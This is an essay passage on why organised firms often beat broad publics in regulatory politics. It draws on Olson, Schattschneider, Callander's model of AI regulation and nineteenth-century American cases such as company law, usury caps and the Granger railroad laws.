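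Much of the argument over AI rules is about who would bear the costs and who would get the benefits. Developers who say that regulation will hand the lead to China are claiming that the whole country would bear the costs, while critics who call licensing a favour to the biggest companies are claiming that the benefits would go to a few. DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance how costs and benefits will be distributed, which applies especially to AI rules. If a testing rule prevents a disaster, the money spent on it seems wasted because nothing happened.

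Wilson also doubted that agencies simply drift towards the industries they oversee. Officials fear catastrophe and ridicule. An official who approves drugs dreads another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, far more than the unseen deaths of patients whom an earlier approval might have saved. An AI regulator would presumably have a similar fear of a visible disaster, which would make capture less likely. Fear of ridicule could make capture more likely if the agency's first rules looked silly.

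### How the public can win

A political entrepreneur is someone who gains votes, office or a reputation by taking up a cause that many people share weakly. Olson discussed the idea in an appendix added in 1971, in response to the economist Richard Wagner's argument that even unorganised people can win laws because politicians want their votes. Olson agreed but maintained that organisation still makes a large difference. Voting takes so little effort that people do it without calculating the return. Olson illustrates this with Samuel Johnson's remark that the English wouldn't give twenty shillings to restore the exiled Stuart royal family, but would be twenty to one in favour if a vote could do it.

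In the worked example, a politician can offer 200 million people $20 each by making some speeches and fighting five companies. The offer helps the politician only if voters notice it and remember who made it. This is a weakness of preventive rules, because voters can't see the accidents that the rules prevent. Politicians who make such offers therefore do best after a scandal or a shock. The Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 gave them such an opening.

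Whether a large public can prevail over a few powerful firms depends partly on how many people are paying attention. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to American political scientists, Schattschneider (1957) argued that small changes in how visible a conflict is, or in how many people it involves, can change who wins, and that every way of organising politics favours some conflicts and suppresses others. Schattschneider's 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People* developed this into a contest between keeping an issue private and making it public. The side that is winning a private conflict wants to keep it private, while the losing side has reason to involve the public.

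In AI policy, a committee negotiation over the definition of a "critical safety incident" is a mostly private conflict, while a ballot measure is a public one. Campaigners who expect to lose in committee therefore have reason to try to move the issue towards the ballot. But large firms also pay consultants to mobilise members of the public against regulation, as Walker shows in *Grassroots for Hire*, although the deceptive versions, known as astroturf, are often ineffective.

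Schattschneider thought that losing the public's attention to a larger, unrelated conflict was a bigger danger to any cause than defeat by its opponents. Whoever decides what politics is about, he said in the address, "runs the country". This is worrying for supporters of AI rules, because a voter who wants AI companies restrained and a voter who doesn't may both choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, and then their disagreement about AI has no effect.

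*Quiet Politics and Business Power*, by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011), argues that business has less influence over policy when voters pay attention. It compares fights over company takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters followed the subject and legislators and journalists deferred to managers as the experts. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". When voters do start to care, as they did about executive pay, politicians can gain by defying business, and expertise and good lobbyists lose much of their value. With only a few case studies, it is hard to tell whether attention made the difference or something that changed along with it. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matches Stigler's exception for majorities with strong feelings.

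By this standard AI was neither quiet nor loud in 2026, because most Americans followed the September news but few voters had ranked AI among their top issues that summer. Public attention also fades. A law passed during a scandal needs years of detailed decisions afterwards, which the affected firms will follow but few voters will. If Culpepper is right, developers will have their best chance to shape the rules in bodies such as New York's new AI office, once news coverage has declined.

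### Does policy follow opinion?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure the public's influence on policy. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 questions, asked in national surveys between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured a policy change, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of a person at the middle of the income distribution and of a person richer than 90% of Americans. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

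The views of middle-income Americans predicted policy when considered alone. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, middle-income Americans' influence fell almost to zero, while the other two groups kept a substantial effect. The estimated chance of a policy change was about 18% when one in five affluent people supported it and 45% when four in five did. Policy also tended to stay the same, and even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

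The results of Gilens and Page (2014) do not prove that the rich rule America, though many readers thought they did. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is difficult to separate their influence statistically. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap small enough to be chance. The political scientist Peter Enns has argued that ordinary people would get most of what they want even if politicians listened only to the affluent, because the two groups agree so often. Gilens and Page's model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides whether a policy passes lies outside it.

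For AI rules, the finding about income is probably less important than the findings about organised groups and inaction. Lundgren and Tallberg's elite respondents put somewhat less weight on safety than other people did, but they still preferred it. The findings about groups and inaction suggest that a proposal with 80% support can easily fail in Congress, and is more likely to fail if the main interest groups oppose it.

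Survey questions are a skewed sample of policy issues, though, because pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news. Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014) avoided this by drawing policy proposals at random. It found that the public can get what it wants, mainly on the few issues that attract its attention. Organised interests don't automatically win on the rest, because most issues attract so little political activity of any kind that it hardly matters. This supports Schattschneider's and Culpepper's view that attention is the scarce resource, but contradicts the idea, which a reader could easily take from Olson and Stigler, that a well-organised lobby is behind every decision.

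### The race against a growing industry

All of these accounts treat the strength of the firms as given, but in a new industry it changes every year. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes regulation of a new technology as a race. People learn what harm a technology does mostly by using it, so a legislature that wants to write good rules has to let the industry grow first. But the industry gains political power as it grows, and by the time the legislature knows which rules to write, it may no longer be able to pass them.

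Callander, an economist at Stanford, lists four things that give an interest group power: the number of votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public finds it, its money, and whether its voters live where elections are decided. The cryptocurrency industry is a cautionary example because it used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

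The essay contains no model or data, but simple arithmetic shows how an industry's growth rate affects whether a law can pass in time. Suppose an industry's harms become clear when its revenue reaches $100 billion, it can block any serious rule once revenue reaches $150 billion, and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. If revenue grows by 20% a year, the industry takes about 2.2 years to go from $100 billion to $150 billion, and the law passes just in time. If revenue doubles every year, the industry takes seven months, and the law fails. Fast growth is dangerous because it shortens the time between when the harms become clear and when the industry can block a law, while passing a law takes just as long. Two years is optimistic for the US Congress, given its veto points.

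The race speeds up as other people come to depend on AI. A hospital that runs on a developer's model has its own reason to oppose a rule that might interrupt the service, and data centres bring jobs to districts far from California and win the industry allies there. In terms of Callander's list, these allies give the industry more votes in more places. Developers already have money but lack public sympathy, and growth hasn't brought them any. Americans are more worried about AI now than they were before ChatGPT came out.

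Callander's argument is weakest in assuming that political power rises with market size. A larger industry is also more visible and makes more enemies, which in Schattschneider's terms widens the conflict. American carmakers were among the largest companies in the world when Congress imposed federal safety standards on them in 1966. The record on AI is mixed. California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws in 2025 and 2026, when the industry was larger than ever. If regulation simply got harder to pass every year, the earlier proposals should have done better than these. But the strictest state proposals failed and Congress has passed nothing, as one would expect if developers could already block demanding rules but not modest ones.

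Callander proposes two ways to slow the industry's side of the race. The first is to put an independent agency in charge of regulating AI early, so that the hurdles that make it hard to pass a law also make it hard to weaken the agency. Callander accepts that the industry might capture the agency, and would prefer a new agency to an old one, or at least a clear choice of agency, so that firms can't seek out the friendliest regulator. The second is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for instance by keeping the firms with the most money apart from those with the most jobs and public goodwill.

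Callander hopes that, in the best case, competing firms would also lobby against one another and reveal what they know about the risks. But the essay also cites a model by Callander and Li in which it is hard to get firms to disclose what they know about harms, and harder still when there is more competition.

Regulators can also act sooner if they learn sooner, and the reporting and audit duties in the state laws give them information before the harms are plain to everyone. These duties cost developers relatively little, which may be why legislatures could pass them. Detailed limits are riskier to write early, because they can go out of date as quickly as the 10^26 training threshold did. A legislature that accepts Callander's argument would do better to use its early strength to create an office with staff, steady funding and the power to tighten rules later. It could then set the exact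 limits when it knows more. New York's law comes closest to this approach.

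## Did giving more people the vote change how powerful firms were regulated?

Olson and Stigler tried to explain why a majority of voters can still lose to a few firms. For much of the nineteenth century, the majority of people in most countries could not vote. Legislatures then extended the franchise, the legal right to vote, first to poorer men and later to women. Those reforms give a rough test of the theories. Adding unorganised voters should change little if firms win mainly because they are better organised than the public, as Olson thought, but a lot if firms win because lawmakers answer to a wealthy minority.

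The history gives some support to the second view. Laws on business tended to differ where poorer people could vote, but they weren't always stricter. American states that let more people vote put tight limits on corporations but looser limits on interest rates. The studies also can't easily separate the effect of the vote from the effect of whatever caused it to spread.

### Company law in Britain and the United States

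A corporation is a business that the law treats as separate from its owners, so it can own property and outlive them. In the early nineteenth century, people could usually form one only with the state's specific permission. In the United States, they needed a special charter, an act of the state legislature that created a single company. Under a general incorporation law, almost anyone could instead form a corporation by filing the right papers.

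Lamoreaux (2014), in *Revisiting American Exceptionalism*, compares how Britain and the American states wrote their company laws. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave cities more seats in Parliament, but afterwards fewer than half of adult men could vote and fewer than one in ten did. The people who organised and financed companies largely shaped Parliament's first general company law, passed in 1844. It made shareholders personally liable for a company's debts but otherwise let the founders write their own rules. Acts in 1855 and 1856 let companies limit that liability to what each shareholder had invested. The Companies Act of 1862 included model governance rules, called Table A, but companies could reject every clause. The only compulsory governance rules were that a company had to hold a general meeting at least once a year and let a three-quarters vote of shareholders change its articles.

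By the time most American states passed their general incorporation laws, nearly all white men could vote. By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and territories had such a law for manufacturing. These laws set how long companies could exist, how much they could borrow and how shareholders had to vote, as four examples from Lamoreaux show.

| State and year | Ceiling on capital | Lifespan | Limit on debt | Shareholder voting |
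|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 1846 | Yes | 40 years | No | One vote per share |
| New York, 1848 | No | 50 years | Yes | One vote per share |
| Pennsylvania, 1849 | No | 20 years | Yes | One vote per share, up to a third of the total |
| Massachusetts, 1851 | Yes | Unlimited | Yes | No rule |

Americans had particular reasons to distrust corporations. Special charters often came with privileges, such as a monopoly on a bridge's tolls or the right to issue banknotes. The party that controlled a legislature gave bank charters to its own supporters. This angered ordinary people who paid the tolls and business people who wanted to compete. Voters therefore wanted the corporate form to be open to everyone, but they also wanted limits on what any corporation could do.

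Wealthy Americans feared that poor voters would take their property. In 1821 James Kent, New York's most senior judge in property and contract disputes, argued against letting men without property vote for state senators, because the poor would covet the wealth of the rich. Those who shared his fears looked to the courts. In 1819 the Supreme Court ruled that a charter was a contract that a state could not cancel on its own, though legislatures soon got round this by writing charters that reserved the right to change them. Judges were also keen to protect creditors. Most states allowed limited partnerships, in which some partners risked only their investment, but the courts made those partners liable for all the firm's debts over small errors in the paperwork. Judges' distrust of voters, along with some voters' hostility to corporations, helped leave American businesses with fewer legal forms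 to choose from than European ones.

Lamoreaux makes a good case that the franchise mattered, but a comparison of two countries can't settle the question, because Britain and the United States also differed in their courts, their systems of government (national or federal) and their experience with special charters. Her most detailed evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where she follows the arguments and the votes.

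### How Pennsylvania's strict rules worked in practice

Pennsylvania dropped its property requirement for voting before the US Constitution took effect, and kept only a small tax requirement. In the presidential election of 1808, 71.5% of its adult white men voted. The state's general incorporation law of 1849 covered only certain industries, such as cotton, iron and paper, and barred companies from owning more than 2,000 acres.

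Companies mostly avoided incorporating under the strict law. Fewer than a dozen had done so five years later, while in 1855 alone the legislature passed 196 private bills to create business corporations or amend their charters. Companies that could afford a lobbyist could get a larger debt limit or permission to build a railway. Pennsylvanians called these lobbyists "borers" and widely suspected them of bribery. The law therefore mainly bound firms that lacked the money or connections to get around it.

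A convention that met in 1872 to rewrite the state constitution banned special charters. This made the general law much more important, because companies could no longer avoid it. Henry Carey, a Republican delegate who admired the British system, wanted the constitution to guarantee people's right to form companies for any lawful purpose. The convention provisionally accepted a version of this, with Republicans voting 40 to 11 in favor and Democrats almost evenly split. Democratic opponents then shifted their argument from the power of big business to the danger for creditors, who might lend to a corner grocery and lose everything when its owners walked away. That worried enough Republicans to defeat the proposal on the final reading, when Republicans voted 27 to 23 to remove it and Democrats 33 to 11.

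Instead, the new constitution included detailed rules for corporations. One required cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate for the board. Suppose a company with 100 shares is electing five directors. Someone with 20 shares has 100 votes and can give them all to one person. The other shareholders have 400 votes, or 80 each for five candidates, so they can't keep that person off the board.

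The general law of 1874 was also strict. It limited most corporations to $1 million in capital, and manufacturing and steel companies to $5 million. The only limit the state senate debated much was a 10,000-acre cap on the land that iron and steel companies could hold. Senators argued over whether to halve it, and none proposed removing it. This is probably the best evidence that popular distrust of corporations constrained politicians of both parties, since Republicans were friendlier to business and had the votes in both houses to write a looser law.

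A few days later, the same senate took up a bill for a "partnership association", a form of business that had limited liability but avoided the word "corporation". The bill was three pages long, compared with 35 for the corporation law, and set no ceiling on capital or land. It passed easily with support from both parties. Andrew Carnegie's steel company used the form in 1892 with capital of $25 million, five times the ceiling in the corporation law. A group of independent oil producers used it to keep Standard Oil from buying control, because existing members had to approve anyone who bought a share.

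The state's judges then made the form risky by holding members personally liable for a company's debts if it had not described its property accurately enough when it registered. One electrical company listed 151 items, including 109 porcelain lampshades at 13 cents each, and still had to win an appeal to protect its members. Use of the form in Philadelphia peaked in the 1890s and then collapsed. Lamoreaux thinks nobody persuaded the legislature to fix the problem partly because the small firms that used the form most were not organised to lobby, as Olson would have expected. The judges were elected, so a wide franchise didn't stop courts from protecting creditors.

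### How Delaware became the friendliest state

New Jersey and Delaware also had a wide franchise and strong movements against corporate privilege, but they adopted much looser laws. In 1888 and 1889 New Jersey made it easy for one corporation to own shares in another, which large firms needed for mergers. Companies from other states moved their charters there. By 1904, fees and taxes on corporations made up 60% of the state's income, and New Jersey had paid off its bonds and abolished its property tax.

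Delaware had opposed corporations, if anything, more strongly than Pennsylvania. Its constitution had required a two-thirds vote in both houses to charter one. But in 1897 a new constitution banned special charters, and in 1899 the state passed a general law that largely copied New Jersey's and charged lower fees. The revenue kept Delaware's law permissive from then on. In New Jersey, voters elected Woodrow Wilson governor in 1910 after a backlash against big business, and in 1913 the state undid its earlier changes. Its income from charters fell at once. The legislature reversed course again, but the companies had gone to Delaware.

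The two states' voters had much the same rights as Pennsylvania's, but the states differed in who would bear the harm from a loose law. Delaware's residents got the fees, while most of the shareholders and customers who might suffer from badly run companies lived elsewhere. Only a small state could do well from this, because low fees from many companies made up a large share of its budget. Pennsylvania loosened its law slowly in response. It removed its ceilings on capital and debt in 1905, but until 1933 it still allowed only listed types of business to incorporate.

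This kind of competition is less of a threat to state AI laws. A corporation could escape Pennsylvania's rules by registering in Delaware, without moving its factories. New York's AI law applies to developers that operate a frontier model in the state, so a developer would have to give up its customers there to escape it.

Voting rights may also have mattered in Britain, though much later. By 1927, half of the companies in a random sample that Lamoreaux studied with two colleagues had directors who never had to stand for election by shareholders. After the Second World War, a Labour government that owed its power to a mass electorate let shareholders dismiss directors by a simple majority. The link to the franchise is plausible but hard to prove, because this change came a century after Britain's first general company law. Lamoreaux concludes that the early franchise limited which laws were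 likely but did not determine them, and she warns against testing the idea by simply comparing statistics across states.

### Interest-rate caps under a narrow franchise

*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Benmelech and Moskowitz, 2010) did compare states statistically, but it studied usury laws, which set the highest interest rate a lender could charge. It covered 33 jurisdictions (32 states and the District of Columbia) between 1787 and 1891. Caps were 1.32 percentage points lower, and therefore stricter, where only men who owned land or paid taxes could vote. This is a large difference, since the average cap was 7.6%. It is also the reverse of what one might expect, because usury laws seem to protect poor borrowers.

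Their explanation is that a low interest-rate cap can keep new competitors out of business. Suppose lenders want to earn 5% on average and the legal maximum is 6%. An established merchant has a 0.5% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, so the lender needs to charge about 5.5%. A newcomer with a 5% chance of default would have to pay about 10.5%, which is above the cap, so the newcomer gets no loan. The merchant can still borrow and faces less competition.

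This theory also predicts that states will relax their caps in a financial crisis, when sharply rising interest rates make the caps hurt established merchants as well. Benmelech and Moskowitz found that all states tended to relax their caps during crises, but states with wealth-based voting were more likely to tighten them again within about five years. If the caps were meant to protect the poor, it would be odd to relax them when credit was hardest to get. After the panic of 1819, five of the nine frontier states that passed laws to delay the seizure of debtors' property also loosened their usury laws.

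Benmelech and Moskowitz compared each state with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. This accounts for lasting differences between states, but not for anything else that changed in a state at about the same time as its voting rules. For example, a state that was opening up to settlers might have dropped its property requirement for voting to attract them and raised its interest-rate cap to attract lenders. Benmelech and Moskowitz accept that legislators' motives are hard to measure and that states probably chose these policies for related reasons. They also think it possible that legislators meant to protect poor borrowers and harmed them by mistake.

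Benmelech and Moskowitz's results seem to contradict Lamoreaux's on company law, but they measure different things. Benmelech and Moskowitz found that states with wealth-based voting were about 22 percentage points more likely to restrict incorporation, meaning that founders needed a special charter from the legislature. Lamoreaux found strict company laws where nearly all white men could vote, but she looked at the conditions a company had to meet once anyone could form one. A wide franchise could plausibly make it easier to start a corporation and also put tighter limits on corporations once they existed. The pattern had exceptions. Delaware, for example, had a wide electorate but no general incorporation law that many companies used until 1899.

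### Banks and stock markets in eighteen countries

Degryse, Lambert and Schwienbacher (2013), in *The Political Economy of Financial Systems*, tested a broader claim with data on 18 present-day democracies from 1830 to 1999. They argue that poorer voters prefer an economy that relies on banks, while richer voters prefer one that relies on stock markets. Shareholders gain when a company's risks pay off. A bank gets back only its loan and interest, so it wants companies to be cautious, as do workers whose jobs depend on those companies.

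The argument depends on the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ranked by wealth. Suppose a country has 100 adults and only the richest 15 own shares. If only the richest 20 can vote, the median voter is about the tenth richest and owns shares. If all 100 can vote, the median voter is about the fiftieth richest and owns none. Politicians who need a majority would then have less reason to protect shareholders, even though nobody's wealth has changed.

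Registered voters made up 17% of the population on average in 1900 and about 71% by 1999. Within a country, an increase of 22 percentage points, the typical variation over time, was associated with a stock market about 25% smaller relative to the economy, bank deposits about 16% larger, and fewer listed companies. The effect on stock-market size was no longer statistically significant when Degryse and colleagues counted votes cast instead of registered voters and compared each country only with itself.

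They also looked for lasting effects in a larger group of 35 countries. If one country gave all adults the vote 25 years later than another, its stock market in 1980–1995 was about 17.5 percentage points larger relative to private lending. By then nearly all of the countries had universal suffrage (South Africa was an exception), so the difference can't come mainly from who could vote at the time. It might come from laws and habits formed earlier, or from something else about countries that were slow to let women vote, such as Switzerland.

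The study measures the size of markets, not the rules that govern them. A stock market can shrink because a legislature regulates it, but also because a war destroys companies or a depression ruins investors. Many countries widened the franchise around the two world wars. The study accounts for events that hit all countries at once, but the wars hit some countries much harder than others. Belgium, for example, loosened the rules on its stock exchange in 1867 and 1873, when few people could vote, and gave all adult men an equal vote in 1919. Yet its stock market kept growing until 1929, and stricter rules came only in 1934 and 1935, after the crash. The Depression explains that timing at least as well as the wider vote does.

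Share prices offer a quicker test, because investors react to a reform before any new law passes. Degryse and colleagues cite Turner and Zhan, who found that investors in British companies reacted badly to the Reform Act of 1867, which gave many more men the vote. This shows what investors feared, but their fears may have been exaggerated.

### What changed when women could vote

Women's suffrage widened the franchise without making the average voter much poorer, so it should have had little effect if new voters mattered only because they had less money. Miller's working draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), found a large effect. American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so Miller could check whether spending and child deaths changed in each state after its own reform. State and local spending on public health rose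 by about 20%, and child mortality fell by 8–15%. The money paid for campaigns that taught families to boil milk and wash their hands, among other things. Deaths fell only from childhood infections such as diphtheria, which those campaigns would have prevented.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because Miller checked several other explanations. Child mortality was not already falling faster in states that were about to give women the vote, and the date of the reform didn't depend on what a state was like in 1900. By 1920, 29 of the 48 states had given women at least some voting rights, and the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution then forced the others to follow. The effect was similar in the states that chose the reform and those that were forced into it, which makes it less likely that states gave women the vote because they already cared more about children's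 health.

In 1921, before politicians knew how women would vote, Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for health programmes for mothers and infants. Miller quotes a historian who thought Congress mainly feared "being punished at the polls". Congress let the funding lapse in 1929, after several elections in which women had not voted as a bloc. Legislators evidently can respond to how they expect people to vote, but the effect may fade if people don't vote that way.

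Evidence from Switzerland, where women got the federal vote only in 1971, points the other way. Jaronicki, in *Does Female Suffrage Increase Public Support for Government Spending?*, compared two national ballots on government spending, one held shortly before the reform and one shortly after, and found that men were more willing than women to approve the spending. Two ballots are weak evidence, since voters may have preferred one proposal for other reasons, but surveys after similar ballots supported the finding. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2022) also report that researchers have found no effects of women's suffrage on Swiss policy. Timing could explain the difference from the United States. American women won the vote when cheap public health measures, such as boiling milk, could save many children, and women's organisations were already campaigning for them. By 1971, Switzerland had little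 need for such campaigns.

The American and Swiss evidence shows that new voters can change policy when they want something specific and groups already exist to press for it, but none of it concerns the regulation of firms. The women's clubs of the 1910s had specific demands and were already organized, which may be why Miller found an effect when others did not.

### Direct election of US senators

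State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment let voters choose them directly. The amendment did not give more people the vote, because it applied to those who could already vote for their state legislature. It did remove a stage at which a firm could influence the choice out of public view. Reformers had complained that railways and other large companies could get their candidate into the Senate by influencing a few legislators. In 1912 the Senate unseated William Lorimer of Illinois because legislators had taken bribes to elect him.

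After 1913, Senate candidates had to campaign statewide, and legislatures could no longer leave a seat empty because they couldn't agree. But each state still had two senators whatever its population, so a minority of Americans could elect a majority of the Senate. Senators could still block a bill by prolonging debate, and Southern states kept preventing most of their Black citizens from voting.

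Congress did not need the amendment to regulate big business. The first major federal laws on railways, monopolies and food safety all came earlier, and even the antitrust laws of 1914 passed a few weeks before the first regular Senate elections under the new system. But senators had begun to answer to voters before the amendment, because many states already held popular votes for the Senate, which their legislators usually respected. The Senate also approved the amendment while its members still mostly owed their seats to legislatures, so public pressure was evidently reaching it by then. Any effect of direct election on business regulation would therefore have been gradual, and would have overlapped with the popular campaigns that produced the laws.

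### More regulation, or regulation for different people?

The evidence better supports the idea that a wider vote changed whom regulation served than the idea that it brought more regulation. Pennsylvania's company law is one of the few cases where a wider vote did bring more regulation. Usury laws were tighter when only the wealthy voted, and New Jersey and Delaware ended up with the loosest company laws in the country despite their wide electorates. The number of rules is also a poor guide to whom they help. Caps on interest rates suited merchants who already had credit, while cumulative voting suited small shareholders who feared a dominant owner.

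This second idea is so flexible that it can explain almost any law after the fact. If a legislature tightens a rule, we can say that new voters wanted protection, and if it loosens one, that they wanted opportunity. Benmelech and Moskowitz avoid this problem better than most, because their theory predicted that states would loosen their caps during a crisis and that the states controlled by the wealthy would be the ones to tighten them again afterwards. Pennsylvania is harder to explain. Its voters wanted to restrain powerful corporations, but the strict rules mostly burdened companies that could not get a special charter, and later those too small to bother incorporating in New Jersey. The rules new voters ask for may therefore not have the effect they want.

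On AI, the nearest equivalent to widening the franchise would be giving ordinary people's views more weight relative to those of the elite. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, elite respondents cared less about safety than other people did, but more strongly preferred government rules to rules written by firms. Giving everyone else more weight might therefore increase demand for safety but reduce pressure for the government to provide it. This is a guess from one survey, but it suggests that the public could end up supporting safety rules that leave a good deal to the developers.

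### Why it is hard to show cause

*Women Leaving the Playpen* (2023), a later version of Slotwinski and Stutzer's study, points out that suffrage reforms are often part of a wider change in society, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Industrialisation, for example, brings workers together in cities, where they can organise to demand both the vote and limits on their employers.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 50 industrial countries and 50 rural ones, and that 80% of the industrial countries and 20% of the rural ones pass factory laws, whoever can vote. Suppose 40 of the industrial countries have widened the franchise, but only 10 of the rural ones. Among the 50 countries with a wide franchise, 34 will have factory laws (32 industrial and 2 rural). Among the 50 with a narrow franchise, only 16 will (8 industrial and 8 rural). The wide-franchise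 countries look more than twice as likely to regulate, although the vote has no effect in this example.

Researchers can account for industry by comparing industrial countries with one another, if they know that industry is the problem and can measure it. Political movements are harder to account for, because they are difficult to measure and often demand several reforms together. At Pennsylvania's constitutional convention in 1837, delegates who wanted to curb corporations also wanted to extend the vote, because they thought the people would do the curbing. The vote may have been a means to regulation there, but the same movement might have won some regulation without it.

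Rulers sometimes extend the vote to calm unrest, and they can regulate an unpopular industry for the same reason, so a link between the two doesn't show that the wider vote caused the regulation. Degryse and colleagues tried to get round this by using two outside influences on the franchise: revolutionary activity in other countries, which might frighten a government into widening the vote, and the number of countries that had already done so. This works only if neither influence affects banks and stock markets in any other way. Revolutions abroad probably do, since they can frighten investors as well as governments. For stock-market size, a statistical check suggested that the simpler estimates might be biased, but the corrected estimates were similar.

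The best study designs use a change in voting rights that people did not choose, or whose timing had little to do with the outcome. Miller's comes closest, because the Nineteenth Amendment imposed women's suffrage on states that had refused it. The same method could test whether those states went on to pass stricter laws on factories or food companies, which would be better evidence about the regulation of powerful firms than public health budgets are.

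## Did rules won by popular movements bind the firms?

Broad voting rights help people win laws, but regulated firms can still weaken those laws in court, in the next legislature or through the officials who enforce them. Between about 1870 and 1930, American movements won laws on railroads, monopolies and workplace safety. Some of these laws changed what firms did, but many did not, and firms helped write several of them.

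### Farmers, merchants and the railroads

Railroads competed for freight between the big cities, but most farm towns had only one line. A farmer could therefore pay more to send grain a short distance than a Chicago merchant paid to send it much further. Farmers could once sue over this before a local jury. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) describes how, from 1863, Congress and the Supreme Court moved nearly all such cases to federal courts, which were further away and less sympathetic to farmers.

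Many farmers joined the Grange, a social and educational society founded in 1867. Its membership passed 750,000 within a few years, according to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*. Between 1869 and 1874, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which typically capped railroad rates and limited price discrimination.

Farmers did not win these laws alone. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society, the Grangers took Wisconsin's state government in 1873 in coalition with the Democrats and the liquor interests. In Iowa, much of the pressure came from merchants in the Mississippi River towns, who were losing the state's grain trade to Chicago. The historian George H. Miller, in *Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa*, found that the Grange had backed a milder bill and was indignant when the legislature passed the strict one. Opponents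 popularised the name "Granger laws" to make the laws look like an attack on property by radical farmers.

The Iowa law of 1874 set maximum rates per mile, close to what railroads charged for long trips to Chicago. The Burlington railroad's managers estimated that their local rates were about a quarter above the new maximums and that the law would cost them $421,000 a year, roughly 40% of the previous year's net earnings. Yet the market value of the Iowa line's shares and bonds stayed fairly steady through 1874. Investors may have doubted the managers' estimate or expected the law to fail.

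The railroads warned that these laws would frighten off the investors who paid for new track. Some raised their lower rates to the legal maximum, according to the encyclopedia entry *Granger Cases*. The railroads also sued, arguing that their charters were contracts that a state could not change and that rate caps took their property without due process. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments in 1877. In *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about grain warehouses, it held that a state could regulate property "clothed with a public interest", and it applied the same reasoning to railroads in companion cases.

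By then Minnesota and Wisconsin had given up their strict laws, and Iowa soon followed. The table uses Kanazawa and Noll's figures for Granges, the society's local branches, per 100,000 people in farming.

| State | January 1875 | July 1876 | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 377 | 157 | Lasted, with repeated court challenges |
| Minnesota | 490 | 271 | Legislature ended rate-setting in 1875 |
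| Iowa | 735 | 382 | Legislature repealed it in 1878 |
| Wisconsin | 284 | 162 | Legislature repealed it in 1876 |

Kanazawa and Noll note that the laws were passed when the Grange was strong and were weakened as it declined. Minnesota's legislature, for example, replaced a board that set maximum rates with a single commissioner who could only inspect the railroads' books and report to the governor. But Illinois kept its law even though it lost a larger share of its Granges than the other three states.

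Two features of the Illinois system may explain why it lasted. Its railroad article was part of the new state constitution that voters approved in 1870, so the legislature could not repeal it by an ordinary vote. Illinois also revised its Granger law in 1873 so that a railroad could argue in court that a rate above the official schedule was reasonable. George Miller shows that the railroads generally accepted this version because they expected a better hearing from judges and commissioners than from legislators.

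The warning about investment had worried some voters, and support for regulation in the 1870 referendum was weaker in Illinois counties that still had no railroad. But Kanazawa and Noll found that regulation, as the state carried it out, apparently did not slow the building of new lines.

### Did the railroads capture the federal commission?

In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that states could not regulate any part of a journey that crossed state lines, which took much of the traffic out of their control. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act a few months later. The act banned railroads from pooling their business to avoid competition, and its short-haul rule barred them from charging isolated customers, mostly farmers, more than they charged to ship similar goods between cities (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast 1990, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce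 Act of 1887*). It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory agency.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the railroads benefited most from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Their price-fixing agreements kept collapsing because members secretly undercut each other, and a federal commission could enforce them. Share prices give this view some support. *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager 1989) found that railroad shares rose significantly when the act passed and fell in the 1890s when courts cut back the commission's powers. If the commission had been hurting the railroads, their shares should have risen after those court decisions.

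But share prices react to the difference between a law and what investors expected, and investors had reason to expect a law that was worse for the railroads. In July 1886 the House of Representatives voted 134 to 104 for a bill that was tougher on the railroads than its rival, and the final act was a compromise between the House and the Senate. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, found that members from the former Confederate states backed the tougher bill by 57 to 4. Members' general voting record on economic questions also predicted their votes on railroads better than the economic interests of their districts did. This suggests that broad hostility to large corporations, strongest in the South, did much to get the act passed, which is hard to reconcile with Kolko's account.

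Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) take a middle position in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, arguing that Congress had to satisfy two powerful groups. Farmers on single-line routes got relief from high short-haul rates, and railroads got help keeping long-haul rates up. Long-haul customers who had benefited from competition paid for both.

*Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Marc Law, 2024) surveys research showing that the commission favoured the long-haul railroads at first but came to favour their customers as those customers organised. The commission refused to let rates rise even as costs rose, and one historian blames it for driving railroads into insolvency. If that is right, it did bind the firms, perhaps too tightly, but only decades after the movement that had demanded it.

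### Laws against the trusts

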